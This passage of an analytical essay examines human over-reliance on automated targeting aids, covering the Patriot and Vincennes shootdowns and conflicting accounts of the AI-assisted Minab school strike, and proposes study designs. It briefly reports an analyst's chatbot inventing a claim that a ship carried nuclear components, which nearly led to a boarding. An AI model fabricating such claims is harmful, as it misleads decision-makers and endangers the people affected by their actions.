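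John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns, went further in *Patriot Wars* (2017), arguing that the Army had trusted the automation uncritically and had not prepared soldiers for the difficult job of supervising it. Hawley knew the system well, but this interpretation applies to the whole Patriot force, so it doesn't explain why these crews fired when others did not.

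The crews acted on wrong classifications, which is over-reliance by the definition used in experiments. How much they trusted the system is unknown. A crew member with serious doubts might still have fired, because letting a real missile through seemed so dangerous.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a different reading of the case from the excessive trust in automation it is often used to illustrate.

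Aegis data correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, and also showed that it was transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a code they associated with an Iranian fighter, and the crew did not act on the correct altitude data. The investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously.

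Later analysts have proposed that the system contributed by reassigning the airliner's original track number to another aircraft, so that someone who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude. If so, the crew may have relied on correct data about the wrong aircraft. The recordings do not show what each person looked at, or whether they misread it. An experiment that measured only whether people accept wrong advice would not have predicted this disaster, in which people under stress overlooked or misread correct information.

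### AI-supported targeting and the Minab school strike

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

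The UN mission held the United States responsible and found that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. That finding does not establish whether anyone skipped a check because they trusted Maven. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began its own investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. Public accounts of how much people relied on Maven therefore come from unnamed sources, and they conflict.

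Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg. An outdated record listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The record was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned the site as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. If this is accurate, they took the absence of an alert to mean that the records were sound, which is an error of omission. Palantir denies that there is evidence its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

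CNN's sources described almost the opposite mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed repeated warnings for "expediency". That would be under-reliance on correct advice. Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people. A log of which alerts appeared, who saw them and what they did next would do much to settle the question.

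In a third account, AI had little to do with the failure. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Other reports support the claim that the failure began with people. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says one analyst had concerns in 2019 and complains that the military kept revalidating the target.

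Over-reliance is still possible when a record is stale, because a careful reviewer might have caught the error. But a reviewer without Maven would have read the same record. To show that the software made the mistake more likely, investigators would need to know how often reviewers caught stale records without it.

Speed is a rival explanation, because officers with too little time may approve a target whether or not they trust the software that recommended it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Torpey reports that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike told reporters that there was initially "some confusion on why it was on the target list". If that confusion arose before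 the strike, the strike went ahead despite somebody's doubts, but confusion that arose afterwards is no evidence of doubt at the time.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Even if confirmed, this would not show whether that person had studied the target for an hour or not at all. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

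### Why correct reliance leaves little trace

Investigators open a file when something goes badly wrong, so their files can overstate how often officers over-rely on machine advice. Suppose officers receive 10,000 recommendations in a campaign, of which 100 are wrong. They reject 90 of the wrong ones and accept ten, and five of those ten lead to investigations. Officers accepted wrong advice in all five investigated cases, although their true over-reliance rate was 10 per cent. If they also rejected 500 sound recommendations, the files would not include those rejections.

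Publicly reported successes can be hard to verify. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Lieutenant General Michael Conley's testimony to senators about an AI tool that warns aircrews of Iranian threats within two to three seconds, instead of 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said data indicated that the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days. Faster warnings probably helped, but counting the aircraft saved requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Conley did not present the data or say how often crews ignored a sound warning or changed course because of a false one.

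Near misses could fill part of the gap. Torpey mentions an analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The error reportedly almost led US forces to board the ship. Such cases show only errors that somebody caught in time, and they become public only if someone discloses them.

### Designs that would test transfer

Before a unit deploys, researchers could register predictions of how often officers will accept wrong advice and which of two displays will lead to fewer such errors, using a classified registry if necessary. They would also register how they will decide which recommendations were wrong. This would prevent them from finding a match between study results and wartime behaviour after the fact, as admirers of the Naval War College's games can.

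Suppose researchers predict from an exercise that officers will accept 20 per cent of wrong recommendations, and that they will accept fewer with display B than with display A. In the first months of operations, officers accept 12 of 30 recommendations later shown to be wrong: eight of 15 with display A and four of 15 with display B. The overall rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the predicted rate was too low. The displays differ in the predicted direction, but with 15 cases each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

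Such a test needs logs like those from exercises, kept for every recommendation, including those officers reject. The *Vincennes* case shows why, since the recorded data contradicted what the crew remembered. To avoid studying only disasters, reviewers should draw cases at random, perhaps 200 a month, and judge each recommendation without knowing what the officer did or how it turned out. The truth will be harder to establish for targets that nobody struck, because no one may ever visit the site. As in planted-error studies, the findings must not reach officers' superiors, or officers may start checking recommendations just to look good in the log.

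Matched tasks would separate the effect of war from differences between cases. Researchers could take real decisions from the logs and give them to similar crews at home, with the same experience, software, information and time limit. If deployed crews accepted 45 per cent of the wrong recommendations and crews at home accepted 30 per cent of the same ones, something about war probably raised reliance. Researchers would need to leave out well-known incidents, since anyone who recognised Minab would reject the target.

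Deployed crews could work through a few recorded cases at the end of a shift, when they are tired from wartime duty. They should do this in a separate training mode, because planting false targets in a live weapons system would be indefensible. Comparing their answers with those they gave before deployment would show what fatigue and long exposure had changed, although the crews would still know that nobody could die.
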